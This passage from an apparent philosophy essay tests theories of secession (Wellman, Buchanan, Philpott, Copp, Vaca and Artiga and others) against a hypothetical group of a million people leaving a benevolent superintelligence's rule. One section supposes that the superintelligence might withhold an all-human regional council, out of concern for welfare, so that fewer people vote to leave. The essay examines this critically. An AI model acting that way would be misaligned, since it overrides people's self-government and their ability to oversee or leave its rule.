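The objection confuses the evidence for a principle with the reason it is true. A doctor may infer an infection from a fever without circular reasoning, even though the infection explains the fever. The infection might also outlast the fever. In the same way, our reaction to harmless annexation can be evidence that self-determination matters without being what makes it matter. *Secession and Annexation* argues similarly that our condemnation of annexation implies an account of territory based on self-determination.

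But this reply does not rule out other explanations of the same reaction. One is that the colonies people know about were violent and greedy, and people find it hard to adjust their feelings to an imaginary gentle one. Taylor's explanation is that people have a duty to support just institutions, but also some discretion over how they do so. Someone may spend her weekends gardening instead of campaigning for a fairer society, and it would be wrong to force her to campaign. A takeover that made a fairly decent country somewhat more just would likewise force its citizens to serve an end they have no enforceable duty to serve. Taylor can therefore condemn the takeover without giving collective self-determination any value of its own.

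This would count against Wellman's explanation but perhaps not against the million. The discretion Taylor describes ends when people would violate basic rights or make it impossible for political institutions to coordinate everyone's behaviour. Taylor is writing about takeovers, not secession, but a region that could protect basic rights and run its own courts would seem to stay within both limits. It might then be wrong to force its people to keep living under institutions better than the ones they want.

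A defender of the superintelligence could still object that annexation takes self-government away from people who had it, while the million may never have had it. I don't think this difference matters much, because the great-grandchildren of a colonised people have never governed themselves either, and few would say they have lost their claim to independence.

The more serious doubt is about how much self-determination should count against better results. Morris thinks democracy has some value of its own, but not that this value always outweighs the better results a less democratic system might promise. Americans already let unelected judges and central bankers make important decisions. The annexation examples are persuasive partly because the benefits of annexation in them are modest. If a superintelligence could cure most cancers and a human government couldn't, someone who felt sure about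 Germany might reasonably feel less sure about the million.

### Whether a superintelligence's claim lapses

In *Rights and Resistance*, Wellman holds that people's authority over matters that concern only themselves limits what a state may require of them. This suggests that political authority is like a parent's authority over a child, which exists because the child can't yet manage alone and lapses as the child becomes able to. If so, a superintelligence may govern people who can't govern themselves but must step back when they can.

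The comparison helps the million because a child can become an adult without ever becoming as capable as her parent. An accountant's daughter may always do her own taxes worse than her mother would, but this doesn't give her mother authority over her again, even if her mother is the best accountant in the world. That authority depends on whether the daughter can run her own life, and being less capable than her mother doesn't show that she can't.

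In other respects the comparison favors them too much. Children usually grow up whether or not their parents plan for it, but a population doesn't learn to run courts just by getting older. A daughter who leaves home also risks mainly her own welfare, whereas the new government would make decisions for children and for the 280,000 adults in the earlier example who voted to stay. That is more like a daughter who takes her younger brothers with her. Family law offers no clear guidance here. Authorities don't normally remove children from adequate parents just because a better home is available, but a court deciding between two separating parents often considers which would look after the children better.

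Taylor distinguishes two views of states' territorial rights, which match these two legal approaches. On the threshold view, a state has rights over its territory if it protects certain rights and liberties well enough, even if another state would govern more justly. On the maximizing view, the territorial rights belong to whichever state would govern most justly.

If the maximizing view is correct, the superintelligence never loses its claim to the region, because the million will never govern as well as it does. But no other human government would have a right to its own territory either. The superintelligence could peacefully annex every country, and none could justly complain as long as it governed them better. Anyone who thinks that annexing the American zone of Germany would have been wrong has good reason to reject the maximizing view. They would then need another argument to claim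 that the gap in ability alone entitles the superintelligence to keep the region.

*Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) supports the same conclusion with a more general argument. It accepts that AI sometimes sees more than people do, but denies that detecting more errors gives it the authority to decide which of them to correct. Its reasons include biases from an AI's training and judgements that the governed can't audit. A competent and benevolent order might have overcome at least the biases. But the distinction between knowing more and having authority doesn't depend on those faults, although it doesn't establish who has authority.

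Opponents of the million's secession might argue instead from what people would lose. The million would be taking protection away from people who already have it, whereas a country that turns down annexation forgoes an improvement. A woman whose illness only the superintelligence can treat is in much the same position as Bathsheba, and by Wellman's own reasoning, others may have to give up some freedom to rescue her.

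They need not give up their independence, because they could keep the border open and let her go to a hospital in the remaining order, which would be a much smaller sacrifice. Taylor argues similarly that when a state fails its citizens through no fault of its own, because it lacks money, technology or trained people, taking it over is unnecessary if outsiders could supply what is missing. Applied to the million, this suggests that the superintelligence should offer treatment and training, and that the new government would be wrong to refuse them. The reply is weaker for a stroke patient who needs help within the hour and lives three hours from the border.

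On the threshold view, the superintelligence's claim to the region lapses once the group can govern adequately, although duties to particular people may remain. How high the threshold should be is a separate dispute, and if it is set high enough, the claim could persist.

### Divorce, and the difference between a right and a good idea

Wellman compares secession to no-fault divorce, which lets one spouse end a marriage without proving that the other did anything wrong. The comparison suits the million, who have no wrongdoing to prove.

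Wellman defends a right to secede, but he describes himself as "emphatically not a fan" of secession and suspects that people would generally do better if states formed larger unions. He treats whether it is wise to do something as a separate question from whether one has a right to do it. Someone can similarly defend no-fault divorce and still think that couples separate too often.

This matters more when the other party is a superintelligence, because its warnings would probably be correct. It might predict that the million would be poorer within five years, that their children would die younger and that most who voted to leave would regret it. On Wellman's view, they would still have the right to leave even if all of that were true. A forecast would defeat the right only if it showed that the new state could not perform its functions. At some point worse hospitals become inadequate ones,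 but Wellman can't say where that point is because he doesn't say how good a hospital has to be.

Wellman also says that a rich region can still have the right to leave a poor one, but may have to go on supporting the people it leaves behind, as a wealthy spouse often must after a divorce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that courts can make a former husband pay, but nobody can make a newly independent country do so.

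The roles are reversed for the million, because the people leaving are the poorer party. If the comparison with divorce holds, the superintelligence might owe them support for a time, perhaps medicines or help in training doctors. Enforcement would matter less, since a benevolent government would provide this support without a court order. But a state that depended on a superintelligence for its medicines might remain under its influence, whereas a spouse who lives on maintenance payments is at least free of the marriage.

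Wellman ends his book by predicting that once states respect the right to secede, groups will stop voting to use it. He expects closer international cooperation and better protection of rights to make it matter less which state a person belongs to. Morris doubts that this will happen soon, since small states remain vulnerable to powerful neighbours. The prediction also depends on people wanting to leave because of how their state treats them, or because of what a state of their own would bring. The million object to who governs them, so better treatment would not remove their objection.

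## Arguments from personal autonomy and democratic equality

Wellman and Altman hold that a group's right to govern itself can't be reduced to the rights of its individual members, although they think violating it disrespects those members. Other choice theorists try to base the right on individuals' claims. Daniel Philpott derives the group's claim from each member's autonomy, while David Copp and Eric Cavallero derive it from each member's standing as an equal. If either argument works, a right to secede can be justified without Beran's theory of consent or Wellman's account of what states are for.

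### Philpott's Utopians

Philpott's "In Defense of Self-Determination" (1995) argues that self-determination, like democracy, is a means to individual autonomy. Maguire (2022) explains in *A Nationalist Theory of Secession* that Philpott's idea of autonomy is Kantian, meaning that people are autonomous when they act on their own practical reason, and that having plenty of options is not enough. Citizens of a democracy shape the conditions of their lives by taking part in politics and holding representatives to account, and Philpott thinks people in a self-governing group do both more effectively.

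He imagines a group called the Utopians, who have a distinct political identity but no government of their own. Suppose they gain control of all their affairs except defence and monetary policy, which they run jointly with the larger state. Utopians who enjoy politics now achieve more, because outsiders no longer dilute their efforts. Those who prefer to leave politics to others have representatives who speak for Utopians alone. The Utopians only need to want to govern themselves as a particular group, as the million do, even if they aren't a nation.

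Buchanan objects that citizens of a democracy do not govern themselves, because majorities govern them. In a region with 700,000 voters, one person's vote will almost never change a result. Philpott could make the weaker claim that smaller states offer more participation and better representation, but Buchanan doubts this too, since a large decentralised state may give people more levels of government to take part in.

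That reply works for Scotland, whose people already vote in British elections. It works less well for an AI-run order without elections, where the million would go from having no vote to having one. But the superintelligence could give them a vote without letting them leave, and Philpott would probably prefer that. He supports a presumption against secession and in favour of weaker forms of self-determination. He worries that secession could start ethnic conflicts and deprive the remaining citizens of such things as freedom of movement, and that a legal right to leave would let regions blackmail the central government.

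These reasons have little force against the million. We have assumed that their departure threatens nobody, the people who stay would lose access to only one region, and a threat to leave would put little pressure on a superintelligence that can govern well without that region. Philpott's presumption might therefore be weaker here than in most real disputes, although he did not consider such a case.

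### Equal respect: Copp and Cavallero

In work published in 1997 and 1998, Copp argues that treating the members of a society as equals requires letting them decide together whether to form a state. He holds that this right belongs to societies with a territory and a political character, whether or not they are nations. His argument doesn't depend on self-government making anyone freer. Similarly, denying women the vote was wrong even if having it would have made no difference to a particular woman's life. Copp also proposed writing the right into international law. Altman and Wellman praise his proposal but think nobody yet knows enough about the consequences to say whether international law should include such a right.

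Arguments from equality are harder to make against an AI-run order than against rule by other humans. *Decolonization and Self-Determination* (Stilz 2015) reviews several accounts of why it is wrong to deny people a vote. One is that it marks them as inferior to those who have one. If the superintelligence gives nobody a vote, it does not mark any human as inferior to another, though it does, correctly, treat humans as worse at governing than itself.

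Jeremy Waldron's account fares better. He thinks each person has a view of justice that deserves consideration, which a government fails to give if it ignores everyone's views equally. Yet a superintelligence could ask all its citizens for their views and weigh them, perhaps more carefully than any parliament does. The million would have to argue that people are entitled to decide, not merely to be heard. Even then, a vote within the existing order might be enough. Copp's argument favours independence only if equal respect covers the choice of which state to belong to, as well as the choices made inside it.

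In a related argument, Altman and Wellman claim that stopping a group from governing itself when it could do so well fails to respect its members' abilities, much as a law against women driving fails to respect women's. Cavallero objects that being able to do something does not give someone the right to do it. The medical staff at Yale-New Haven Hospital can safely remove his tonsils, and denying this might insult them, but they have no right to operate on him.

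Another critic, Steven Weimer, points out that people in a region such as Scotland already use their political abilities as citizens of a larger democracy, and can still do so if they are refused independence. The million can't use theirs if the superintelligence makes every decision. If they are able to govern, their situation is closer than that of the Scots to the situation of the women who aren't allowed to drive.

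Cavallero's own theory, published in 2017, gives the inhabitants of any territory a right to secede if a majority votes to in a referendum and they can sustain legitimate state institutions. He bases this on each individual's right to equal treatment by the institutions that govern them. Unlike Beran, he accepts that nobody has a right to choose their political associates freely, because everyone must belong to some state. But he argues that a state owes a special justification to people it keeps as members when they would rather belong elsewhere.

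He thinks only repeated referendums can supply one, since they give every preference equal weight. Some people will still be on what they consider the wrong side of a border. Cavallero would tell them that their basic rights are secure and that their preferences count for no more than anyone else's. He would add that any border they liked better would either endanger someone's basic rights or leave more people in their position.

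Maguire doubts that preferences about states matter enough to support a right to secede. If Kent left the United Kingdom, it would probably become a similar liberal democracy, and few people there would find it easier or harder to live as they wished. Most of them would therefore have only a weak interest in the choice, and that interest might not outweigh the burdens on everyone else.

The million's two possible governments differ far more, because the choice between them would affect which diseases doctors could cure, which jobs existed and who made the laws. The million's preferences therefore matter more than those of people in Kent, but so do the preferences of the 280,000 adults in the earlier example who voted to stay. Cavallero's justification also starts with an assurance that everyone's basic rights are secure. The new government could honestly give that assurance to a patient whom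 only the superintelligence can treat if her basic rights don't include such treatment, or if she can get it across the border. Otherwise, counting her preference equally isn't enough to justify the decision to her.

### Waters and communities that define themselves

Copp still has to identify a society before it can vote. In *Boxing Pandora*, the legal scholar Timothy William Waters (2020) proposes a right to secede that avoids this step. Under the proposal in the book's central chapter, *A New Right to Secession*, communities identify themselves without reference to existing provinces or other units. They must form a majority in some area and establish themselves as a political community by winning a plebiscite there.

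Waters accepts that shared history matters. Answering critics in *Secession – in America, and America* (2020), he says that people usually want independence because of their history, grievances or culture, but that they should show this wish by voting. He thinks Kurds would get a very different response if they based their claim to a state on votes rather than ancestry. He also notes that Catalan separatists have been careful to leave Catalan speakers in Valencia, the Balearics, Andorra and France out of their demands.

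This rule would suit the million well because they have no common ancestry. Somebody would still have to propose the area in which they vote, so self-definition doesn't remove the boundary problem.

Waters says little about how capable the new state must be. He sees no evidence that new states treat people worse than existing ones do, and thinks the better state is the one its people want. He would allow other countries to demand human rights guarantees and protection for minorities before recognising a new state, because they have more influence then than they will later. If one superintelligence governed everywhere else, it would be the only government that could recognise the million's state, so it could set the conditions for seceding from its own rule.

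Another argument is that communities get better terms inside a state if they can leave it. Waters expects a right to secede to make governments listen to regions they could otherwise ignore. This argument does little for the million, because a benevolent superintelligence should already be offering them good terms, and it can't give them a government run by humans while it goes on governing them.

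### Vaca and Artiga's argument, premise by premise

The philosophers Moisés Vaca and Marc Artiga (2021) combine much of this work into a single argument. They accept that a group may secede if it has suffered serious injustice. They add that a group that has suffered none may also secede, provided that it meets six conditions:

- **Eligible group.** The group must be of a kind that can hold the right. Vaca and Artiga leave open whether this means only national minorities or any group able to form a viable state.
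- **Fair terms.** The division of wealth and natural resources must be fair to the old state.
- **Regional security.** The new state must not threaten the old one's security.
- **Justice.** The new state must respect basic rights and meet further standards of justice.
- **Equal recognition.** Minorities in the new state must have equal institutional standing.
- **Democratic procedure.** The group must use a procedure agreed with the old state if there is one. Otherwise a democratic decision in its own territory is enough.

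Their main argument has three premises, with an intermediate conclusion at step 3:

1. We should respect the individual autonomy of a group's members.
2. We can do so only if we respect the group's moral right to self-determination.
3. So we should respect the group's right to self-determination.
4. When a group that meets the six conditions secedes, it exercises that right justifiably.
5. So a group that meets the six conditions has a moral right to secede.

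Liberals generally accept the first premise. Vaca and Artiga support the second by appealing to Philpott and Stilz, and to the view that even benevolent colonialism is wrong. They would also accept another argument for step 3, such as Copp's argument from equal respect.

They expect critics to attack premise 4, because a majority that secedes takes dissenters with it. They reply that every democratic decision leaves some people without what they wanted, and they respond separately to Patten's worry about people with loyalties to both sides. Like Wellman, they distinguish the right to secede from the question of whether using it is wise.

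Two of the conditions, justice and equal recognition, could be hard for the million to meet. Justice includes "further standards" beyond basic rights, and Vaca and Artiga don't say how much more these require. For equal recognition, they have in mind groups such as national minorities, whom a new state can accommodate with suitable institutions. But the largest minority in the million's state might be people who wanted to keep the superintelligence, and a state founded to do without advanced AI can hardly give that wish the same institutional standing as the majority's. The state could let them use AI services across the border, but that concession wouldn't amount to equal recognition.

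Vaca and Artiga think the first two premises are hard to deny. That is reasonable for Scotland or Quebec, but premise 2 is much less obvious when the government people want to leave already gives them a great deal of freedom.

### Whether human self-government makes people more autonomous

A superintelligence might let a teacher in the region choose her work, religion, friends and opinions, and protect her from anyone who would interfere. It would also decide what the schools must teach, which acts are crimes and how much tax she pays. Would she become more autonomous if she and her neighbours made those decisions instead?

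Stilz gives the best reason to think so. She distinguishes people's interests as "takers" of institutions, who benefit from being governed well, from their interests as "makers", who want to decide together how to live. She draws on attempts to reform colonial rule. Under the League of Nations' Mandate System, established in 1919, colonial powers had to report every year on how they governed, and a commission investigated abuses. Even if such reforms had fully served colonised people's interests as takers, most of us would still object to foreign rule.

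In later work, which Maguire discusses, Stilz connects this interest to autonomy. When a state forces people to do something, it replaces their judgement with its own, and states do this across the whole of life. This threatens people's autonomy less when institutions reflect their shared will about how they should be ruled and by whom. The million's complaint is about who rules them. The teacher may agree with every law the superintelligence makes and still reject it as the lawmaker.

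The best opposing argument begins with how little politics matters to most people. Maguire borrows a comparison from the philosopher David Enoch. Forcing a blood transfusion on a patient who is merely afraid of needles may be wrong, but it does much less damage to her ability to live on her own terms than forcing one on a Christian Scientist, which overrides one of the central commitments of her life.

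Maguire thinks most political opinions are more like the fear of needles. In the mid-1980s, 63 to 65 per cent of Americans said the federal government spent too little on "assistance to the poor", but only 20 to 25 per cent said it spent too little on "welfare". If people's opinions are that shallow, they may lose little autonomy by living under institutions they don't endorse.

Leaving could also reduce their autonomy in everyday life. If the teacher goes blind because no local surgeon can perform an operation that the superintelligence performs every day, she loses more control over her life than she could gain from a vote.

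The survey evidence is weaker than it looks, because people can be muddled about welfare spending and still care deeply about whether humans govern them. Someone who understands the value of the superintelligence's medicine and would still give it up for human government probably holds that view as firmly as many people hold a religion. In reply to a similar point, Maguire says that people who know little about their institutions are unlikely to have deep convictions about them. That may be true of many voters, but we can't assume it's true of people who have thought hard about leaving.

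Maguire also argues that a peaceful annexation would wrong nearly everyone in the annexed country, including people with no interest in politics, so the wrong can't be a loss of political autonomy. His criticism is therefore compatible with the million having a claim on some other ground, such as equal respect.

Premise 2 is therefore plausible for people whose objection to AI rule is central to their lives, but doubtful for people with only a mild preference. A vote count can't distinguish between the two groups. If 60 per cent vote to leave but only 10 per cent care deeply, the argument from autonomy supports secession much less than the result suggests.

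Even where the premise holds, it may not require independence. Stilz takes no position on whether secession best serves people's interest in being makers of their institutions, and mentions federalism and devolution as alternatives. She thinks persistent alienation alone can justify imposing at least moderate burdens on others, and that a claim is stronger when people also lack representation. The million might be both alienated and unrepresented. But if the superintelligence let the region write its own laws and promised not to overrule them, the teacher would already be a maker of most of the institutions she lives under. The case for full independence would then depend on how much it matters that the superintelligence could break its promise.

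### Five choice theories compared

The five theories agree more about voting than about why a vote should count. They also differ in how much they require of a new government, and none was written with a political order run by AI in mind.

| Theorist | What grounds the right | What capacity is required | What vote is required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beran | Adults' authority to choose their associations | Enough people and resources to do a state's basic work permanently, with temporary help allowed | A majority in the territory, with further votes in parts that want to decide separately |
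| Wellman | The group's claim to self-determination, where states can still do their work after the border moves | Both states must be able to perform the necessary functions, and the new one must be willing to | A majority in the territory |
| Philpott | Members' individual autonomy, with a presumption in favour of self-government short of secession | The new state must protect minorities and not endanger the old one | A majority in the territory |
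| Copp | Equal respect for a society's members | The group must be a society with a territory and a political character | A democratic decision by the society |
| Vaca and Artiga | Members' individual autonomy, which requires respect for group self-determination | The new state must be viable and just, and give minorities equal standing | A procedure agreed with the old state, or otherwise a democratic decision in the territory |

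## The case against a right to leave by majority choice

All five theories let a majority move a border without showing that anyone has wronged it. Allen Buchanan, the leading remedial theorist, has opposed this since his 1991 book *Secession*. He objects to what a general right to leave would take from other people, and to how governments and separatists would behave if they knew it existed.

Several of these objections are much weaker here because they assume that states need their regions for taxes or trade, and a superintelligence may need nothing from the million. But people who are outvoted would lose far more than they would in Scotland or Quebec, which strengthens the objections about them.

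### Whether democracy includes a right to redraw borders

The right of voters in a democracy to decide what their government should do doesn't imply that some of them may decide where the country ends. Buchanan holds that a state's territory belongs to its whole people, so the residents of one region can't decide by themselves to take part of it. Dion, who was Canada's Minister of Intergovernmental Affairs when he wrote *Democratic governance and the principle of territorial integrity* (2003), adds that democracy calls for loyalty among all citizens. He thinks a state that granted secession on demand would be impossible to govern.

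Vaca and Artiga reply with an example in which 49 per cent of a country's voters want to let a region go, including every voter in the region. On Buchanan's view the region must stay, which Vaca and Artiga find hard to accept. They add that philosophers still disagree about who has rights over territory, so anyone who gives those rights to the whole people must justify that choice, just as a secessionist must justify giving them to the region. Their example is persuasive, but it is less helpful for judging a region that splits 60 to 40.

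The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a related claim that citizens who may live anywhere in their country have some right to all of it. Choice theorists can answer that the people who live in a region have a stronger claim to it, at least if their work and plans depend on being there. If the million seceded with their region, a shopkeeper at the other end of the AI-run order would lose the option of moving there, unless the new state let her in, but she would probably lose little else.

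Buchanan's view also applies best to a self-governing people. If the superintelligence's subjects take no part in governing, it is unclear in what sense they jointly hold the territory. The superintelligence might say that it holds the land on behalf of everyone, but that would include the million.

### Threats to leave

In 1991 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that a constitution should not contain a right to secede. According to the encyclopedia, he reasoned that a minority that can easily leave has less reason to persuade others. It can also threaten to leave whenever it is about to lose a vote, which gives it something close to a veto. Buchanan shares the worry about threats but thinks Sunstein goes too far, since a constitution could include hurdles to secession such as waiting periods, as Ethiopia's does.

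Wellman's comparison with no-fault divorce suggests a reply to both of them. A wife who is free to leave can threaten to do so in an argument about money, yet few people conclude that she should need her husband's permission. Regions that couldn't run a state would also lack the threat, because the capacity condition denies them the right to secede. Vaca and Artiga add that most such threats would not be credible, because secession is expensive and a regional government would first have to win a vote at home.

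Leventoglu, Vanberg and Waggoner (2025) argue in *Federalism, political imbalance, and the right to secession* that a weak region may need the threat of secession. In their model, two regions produce more together than apart, and whichever holds power in a given period proposes how to divide the proceeds. The other region can accept the proposal, refuse it and cause a deadlock that leaves both worse off, or secede if the constitution allows it.

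Some invented figures show how this works. Each region produces 100 a year alone, and together they produce 240. The larger region holds power nine years in ten. Deadlock costs each region 20 for that year, leaving costs each of them 5 once, and both value next year's income at 90 per cent of this year's. The model then gives the smaller region these amounts per year:

| | No right to leave | Right to leave |
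|---|---|---|
| When the larger region holds power | 80 | 93.5 |
| When the smaller region holds power | 160 | 160 |
| Average | 88 | 100.2 |

Without a right to leave, the larger region only has to offer enough to avoid deadlock. The smaller region could get 100 on its own, so it would join only if it could leave later. *Political Bargaining in a Federation* has a less encouraging result, in which regions distort their own policies to improve their bargaining position and the minority may end up worse off.

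In the model by Leventoglu and colleagues, the larger region pays because it gains from the union. A superintelligence that gains nothing from the million people would have no such reason to pay, so they couldn't use the threat of leaving to blackmail it or to protect themselves.

A benevolent superintelligence that governed a region would care what happened to the people there, so the region's leaders could use the threat of secession to demand more money. They could say that without the money the region will leave, and its children will die of diseases the superintelligence can cure. A hunger striker has the same kind of power over a government that wants her to live. The superintelligence could remove much of this power by promising to treat the children even after secession, provided that the new state let them travel.

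### How governments and separatists would respond

Buchanan thinks we should judge a right to secede by how it would work in actual institutions, because a right that looks harmless in one imagined case may still do damage when people plan around it. According to the academic blog Crooked Timber (2007), his 1997 article "Theories of Secession" rejects a primary right partly because it would discourage states from decentralising.

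Buchanan argues in *Federalism, Secession, and the Morality of Inclusion* that if international law let any province secede by majority vote, a centralised state would hesitate to create provinces. It might also stop members of a minority from moving to a region where they could become the majority. Separatists would have reason to gather in one region and drive out their neighbours before the vote. Something like this happened in Kansas before the American Civil War, when the prospect of a vote on slavery led supporters and opponents to try to force each other out of the territory.

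Vaca and Artiga answer that Buchanan's predictions describe opposite effects. A state that fears losing a region might refuse it self-government, but a state that wants to stop the region from leaving might offer it more. They think these effects could roughly cancel out, and that denying the right also has bad effects, because a state can ignore a minority that cannot leave. But both predictions could be correct without the effects cancelling out, because a government might make concessions where separatists are already strong and refuse any local self-government where they are still weak.

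A benevolent superintelligence might hold on to a region out of concern for the people there, though not out of pride or greed. Suppose it expects that an all-human regional council would make people more likely to vote to leave, and that many of them would die younger if they left. Concern for their welfare would then give it a reason never to create the council. Altman and Wellman's rule against withholding the means of self-government would forbid this, but the superintelligence would still be tempted to do it.

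Two of Buchanan's other arguments barely apply to the million. He argues that his own theory gives states good incentives, since a just state keeps its territory and an unjust one risks losing it. We have assumed a benevolent government, which doesn't need that incentive. Buchanan also objects that a general right to secede would let the "haves" abandon the "have nots". He suspects that a wish to stop subsidising poorer citizens partly motivated Biafra's attempt to leave Nigeria, Katanga's attempt to leave Congo and Slovenia's exit from Yugoslavia. The million would make themselves poorer by leaving, so this objection doesn't fit them.

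Buchanan prefers dividing authority inside existing states to secession, with groups given real powers over land, resources and taxes. He calls secession a conservative response to state power because it produces one more state of the usual kind. The million could ask for a similar division, with humans making all the region's laws and the superintelligence running only hospitals and disaster relief. As with any form of autonomy, they would still depend on the superintelligence not to take back the power to make laws.

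### The argument from risk

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that both choice theorists and remedial theorists are wrong to look for one rule that covers both safe and dangerous secessions. Its example of a dangerous secession is Croatia's, which declared independence from Yugoslavia in 1991 without committing itself to minority rights. Many Serbs in Croatia remembered Croats massacring Serbs in the Second World War, and Serbian leaders who wanted a larger Serbia easily mobilised them to fight. Few people who knew the region's history would have expected a peaceful separation. Buchanan also blames foreign governments for recognising the new states without insisting on guarantees for minorities.

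A choice theorist could say that Croatia had a right to secede but that the danger of war outweighed it. The encyclopedia argues that there was no right to outweigh:

1. A group has a claim-right to secede only if others have a duty not to interfere.
2. If a secession is likely to cause large-scale violence, and the group is not suffering serious injustice, others have no such duty and may even have a duty to intervene.
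3. So in those circumstances the group has no claim-right to secede.

It adds that Wellman can't consistently disagree, because his capacity condition means that a group has no right to secede if its new state would probably fail to protect people. A risk of regional war is at least as serious as a risk of bad courts, so it would be arbitrary to say that the risk of bad courts cancels the right while the risk of war only outweighs it.

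Whether a group had a right to leave affects what others owe it if they stop it from leaving. If the group had a right that the danger outweighed, it has lost something it was entitled to, and others should probably help it look for a safer way to get it. If it had no right, they may owe it nothing.

This argument would let a government cancel a region's right to secede by threatening to attack it. Perhaps the right should depend on who is being asked to respect it. Neighbouring countries might be free to discourage a secession that would bring war to their own citizens, whoever was to blame, but the government making the threats could not use them as a reason to deny the right.

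Norway's departure from Sweden in 1905 is an example of a low-risk secession. The encyclopedia argues that Sweden could not reasonably have demanded proof of injustice before letting Norway go, and that the same holds for Quebec and Scotland today. Where the danger is low, a group's wish to govern itself may be enough to justify secession. This is plausible, but Norway is an imperfect example of a unilateral right to secede. Its parliament declared the union over before talks began, but the encyclopedia counts the separation as consensual because the two sides negotiated it.

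From their neighbours' standpoint, the million are like the Norwegians, so on this argument it would be excessive to make them prove an injustice before leaving.

But our assumption that they are no threat covers only people outside the region. The region also contains children who had no vote and the 280,000 adults in the earlier example who voted to stay, and they are innocent people too. Norwegians already had their own parliament and courts, and they kept their doctors when they left Sweden. If "risk is risk", in the encyclopedia's words, a large rise in deaths from untreated illness should count against the right to secede just as deaths in a war would. The million's secession is therefore low-risk only if their new government can protect people well enough.

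Outsiders may also have to consider the precedent. The encyclopedia warns that accepting one secession by majority vote could encourage groups that don't meet the choice theorists' own conditions, especially while no impartial body exists to check whether they do. After the million leave, a second region might vote to leave because its leaders want to oppress their neighbours. The precedent would be less of a risk for a superintelligence that could reliably tell the two regions apart than it is for governments now.

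### People who lose the vote

In *Democratic Secession from a Multinational State* (2002), the political theorist Alan Patten objects that a majority vote distributes what people want unfairly. His objection concerns a state that already recognises its minority nation properly. Some people in the minority's region identify only with the smaller nation, some only with the larger state, and some with both. If the region leaves, the first group gets everything it wants and the second gets nothing. If it stays, all three groups get something, which Patten thinks is better even if the first group is the largest.

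Vaca and Artiga reply that this would block almost any secession, since every region contains some people with other loyalties. They imagine a region where 90 per cent want independence, 5 per cent identify only with the existing state and 5 per cent identify with both. It seems wrong to let the 10 per cent decide. They add that if 80 per cent of the whole country voted to let the region go, Patten's reasoning would still favour keeping the country together, although most people would not want that.

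Both examples use lopsided majorities, so they show that numbers must matter at some point, but not that 60 per cent is enough. Vaca and Artiga have a better reply to a later version of the objection, in which Patten argues that secession replaces a state that recognises both identities with one that recognises only the majority's. They answer that the new state could also recognise both, and could invite an outside body to check that it keeps its promises. Patten accepts that good reason to expect such arrangements might remove this objection.

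His reasoning also applies differently to the million. A person can be both Scottish and British, but two governments can't both have the final say over the same law. Someone who objects to the superintelligence having that power would get very little of what she wants from a regional council that it can overrule. Medical care is easier to share, and an independent state with an open border could give its losing side some of what it wants, so a preference for compromise doesn't automatically favour the existing order.

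Lister (2015), in *Self-Determination, Dissent, and the Problem of Population Transfers*, argues that choice theorists should admit, by their own reasoning, that a new state wrongs the residents who voted to stay. If those residents have only suffered an ordinary political defeat, like losing a vote on taxes, then so has a region whose country votes to keep it against its will. Yet choice theorists think the country would wrong that region. Lister cites a similar point from Buchanan, that a local majority's right to secede is a right to decide its neighbours' citizenship for them.

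Beran's recursive votes would help people who live together in one district but not those scattered among their opponents. Cavallero answers that a vote gives everyone's preference equal weight. This explains why the smaller group should lose, but it doesn't show that losing does them no harm. Lister doesn't go so far as to call the theories inconsistent, because he thinks the new state can make up for the wrong.

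He also thinks many of the losers will leave, whether or not anyone intends it. His examples include the compulsory exchange of populations between Greece and Turkey in 1923, the partition of India in 1947 and the slow departure of Serbs from Kosovo. Choice theorists condemn such expulsions, but Lister argues that a theory must deal with its predictable results. He proposes that the new state help dissenters who want to move, perhaps by buying their homes and businesses at their market value before the split. People who stay must have full rights, so that the offer doesn't become a way of getting rid of them.

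Buying out residents who want to leave could be expensive for a new state of a million people. If 70,000 households wanted to go and each owned a home worth $200,000, the government would need $14 billion to buy the homes, and it might have to resell them for much less. The order the new state seceded from could easily take these people in and might pay for the homes. But every doctor or engineer who left would make the new state harder to run.

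The pressure to move might also come from illness. A man whose cancer only the superintelligence could treat might have to leave even if all his neighbours were kind to him. Lister is mainly concerned with people who move because they don't want to belong to the new state, so this patient may fall outside his definition. He would still have lost his home because of the vote, so this objection is more serious for the million than for a region like Scotland.

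### Whether only nations qualify

Maguire (2023) argues in *Self-Determination and Secession* that a group has no claim to secede if its new state would put minorities at risk of "justified alienation". Persecution could cause this alienation, as could a lasting lack of political influence or a public life too narrow to include them. Maguire argues that nations can meet this condition but religious groups can't, because a religious identity is too narrow to be the main identity of a state whose citizens have different beliefs.

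Maguire also thinks that only nations have a presumptive claim to leave a legitimate state because, as Maguire argued in the earlier thesis, belonging to the same nation can be a valuable relationship in itself. On this view, people who merely share a region, such as Albertans, have no such claim, so neither do the million.

A choice theorist could ask why a shared nationality should count for so much more than a shared wish to live under human government. Oddly, the restriction also means that if the million's descendants came to think of themselves as a nation after a century under the superintelligence, they might gain a right to leave that their great-grandparents lacked, although their complaint was the same.

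The alienation test is harder to dismiss, because a state founded on rejecting advanced AI might look rather like a religious state to the 40 per cent who voted against it. They would be an ordinary opposition if they could campaign for the superintelligence's return, stand for office and win. But if the constitution banned AI rule forever and schools taught children that wanting it was shameful, they would have good reason to feel that the state was not theirs. The million may therefore have to accept that a later majority could vote to go back.

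### Leaving only if it makes the world more just

Weltman's *A Cosmopolitan Instrumentalist Theory of Secession* would replace all these tests with a single test of whether moving the border would make the world more just. The theory is cosmopolitan because it gives every person equal moral weight, whichever group they belong to. Under it, rich people could not found a state to avoid taxes, even if they could run it well. The theory might also allow some secessions that other theories forbid. Californians have not suffered serious injustice, are not a nation and mostly don't want to leave the United States. But if an independent California opened its borders to migrants and this made the world more just, the theory could support its secession.

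Weltman admits that this is hardly a right in the usual sense, because it exists only when secession would increase justice. He compares his theory in some respects to the philosopher Anca Gheaus's proposal that authority over a child should go to the best available parent, not automatically to whoever conceived the child.

That is nearly the opposite of Wellman's comparison, in which a parent's authority ends when the child can manage alone. If authority goes to whoever would use it best, the million have almost no chance of getting it. They could argue that people everywhere would benefit from having one human-run country to move to, but that benefit would have to make up for worse courts and hospitals in the region. They could also argue that self-government is part of justice. Weltman replies that a theory of justice that gives priority to every group's self-determination would turn his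 view into another theory of secession, and he doesn't consider such a theory truly cosmopolitan.

Weltman's view has the same problem as the maximizing view of territory, since it seems to permit peaceful annexation by any government that would rule more justly. It also gives a colony no right to independence if independence would not make things more just.

The theory may not matter much when the choice is between two decent human governments, because it is often hard to tell which would be more just. For the million, the difference in justice could be large and obvious. A defender of their right to leave therefore has to argue that a group may choose a less just government, as long as it is just enough, and can't rely on doubts about whether the superintelligence governs better.

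## How well the new and remaining governments must protect rights

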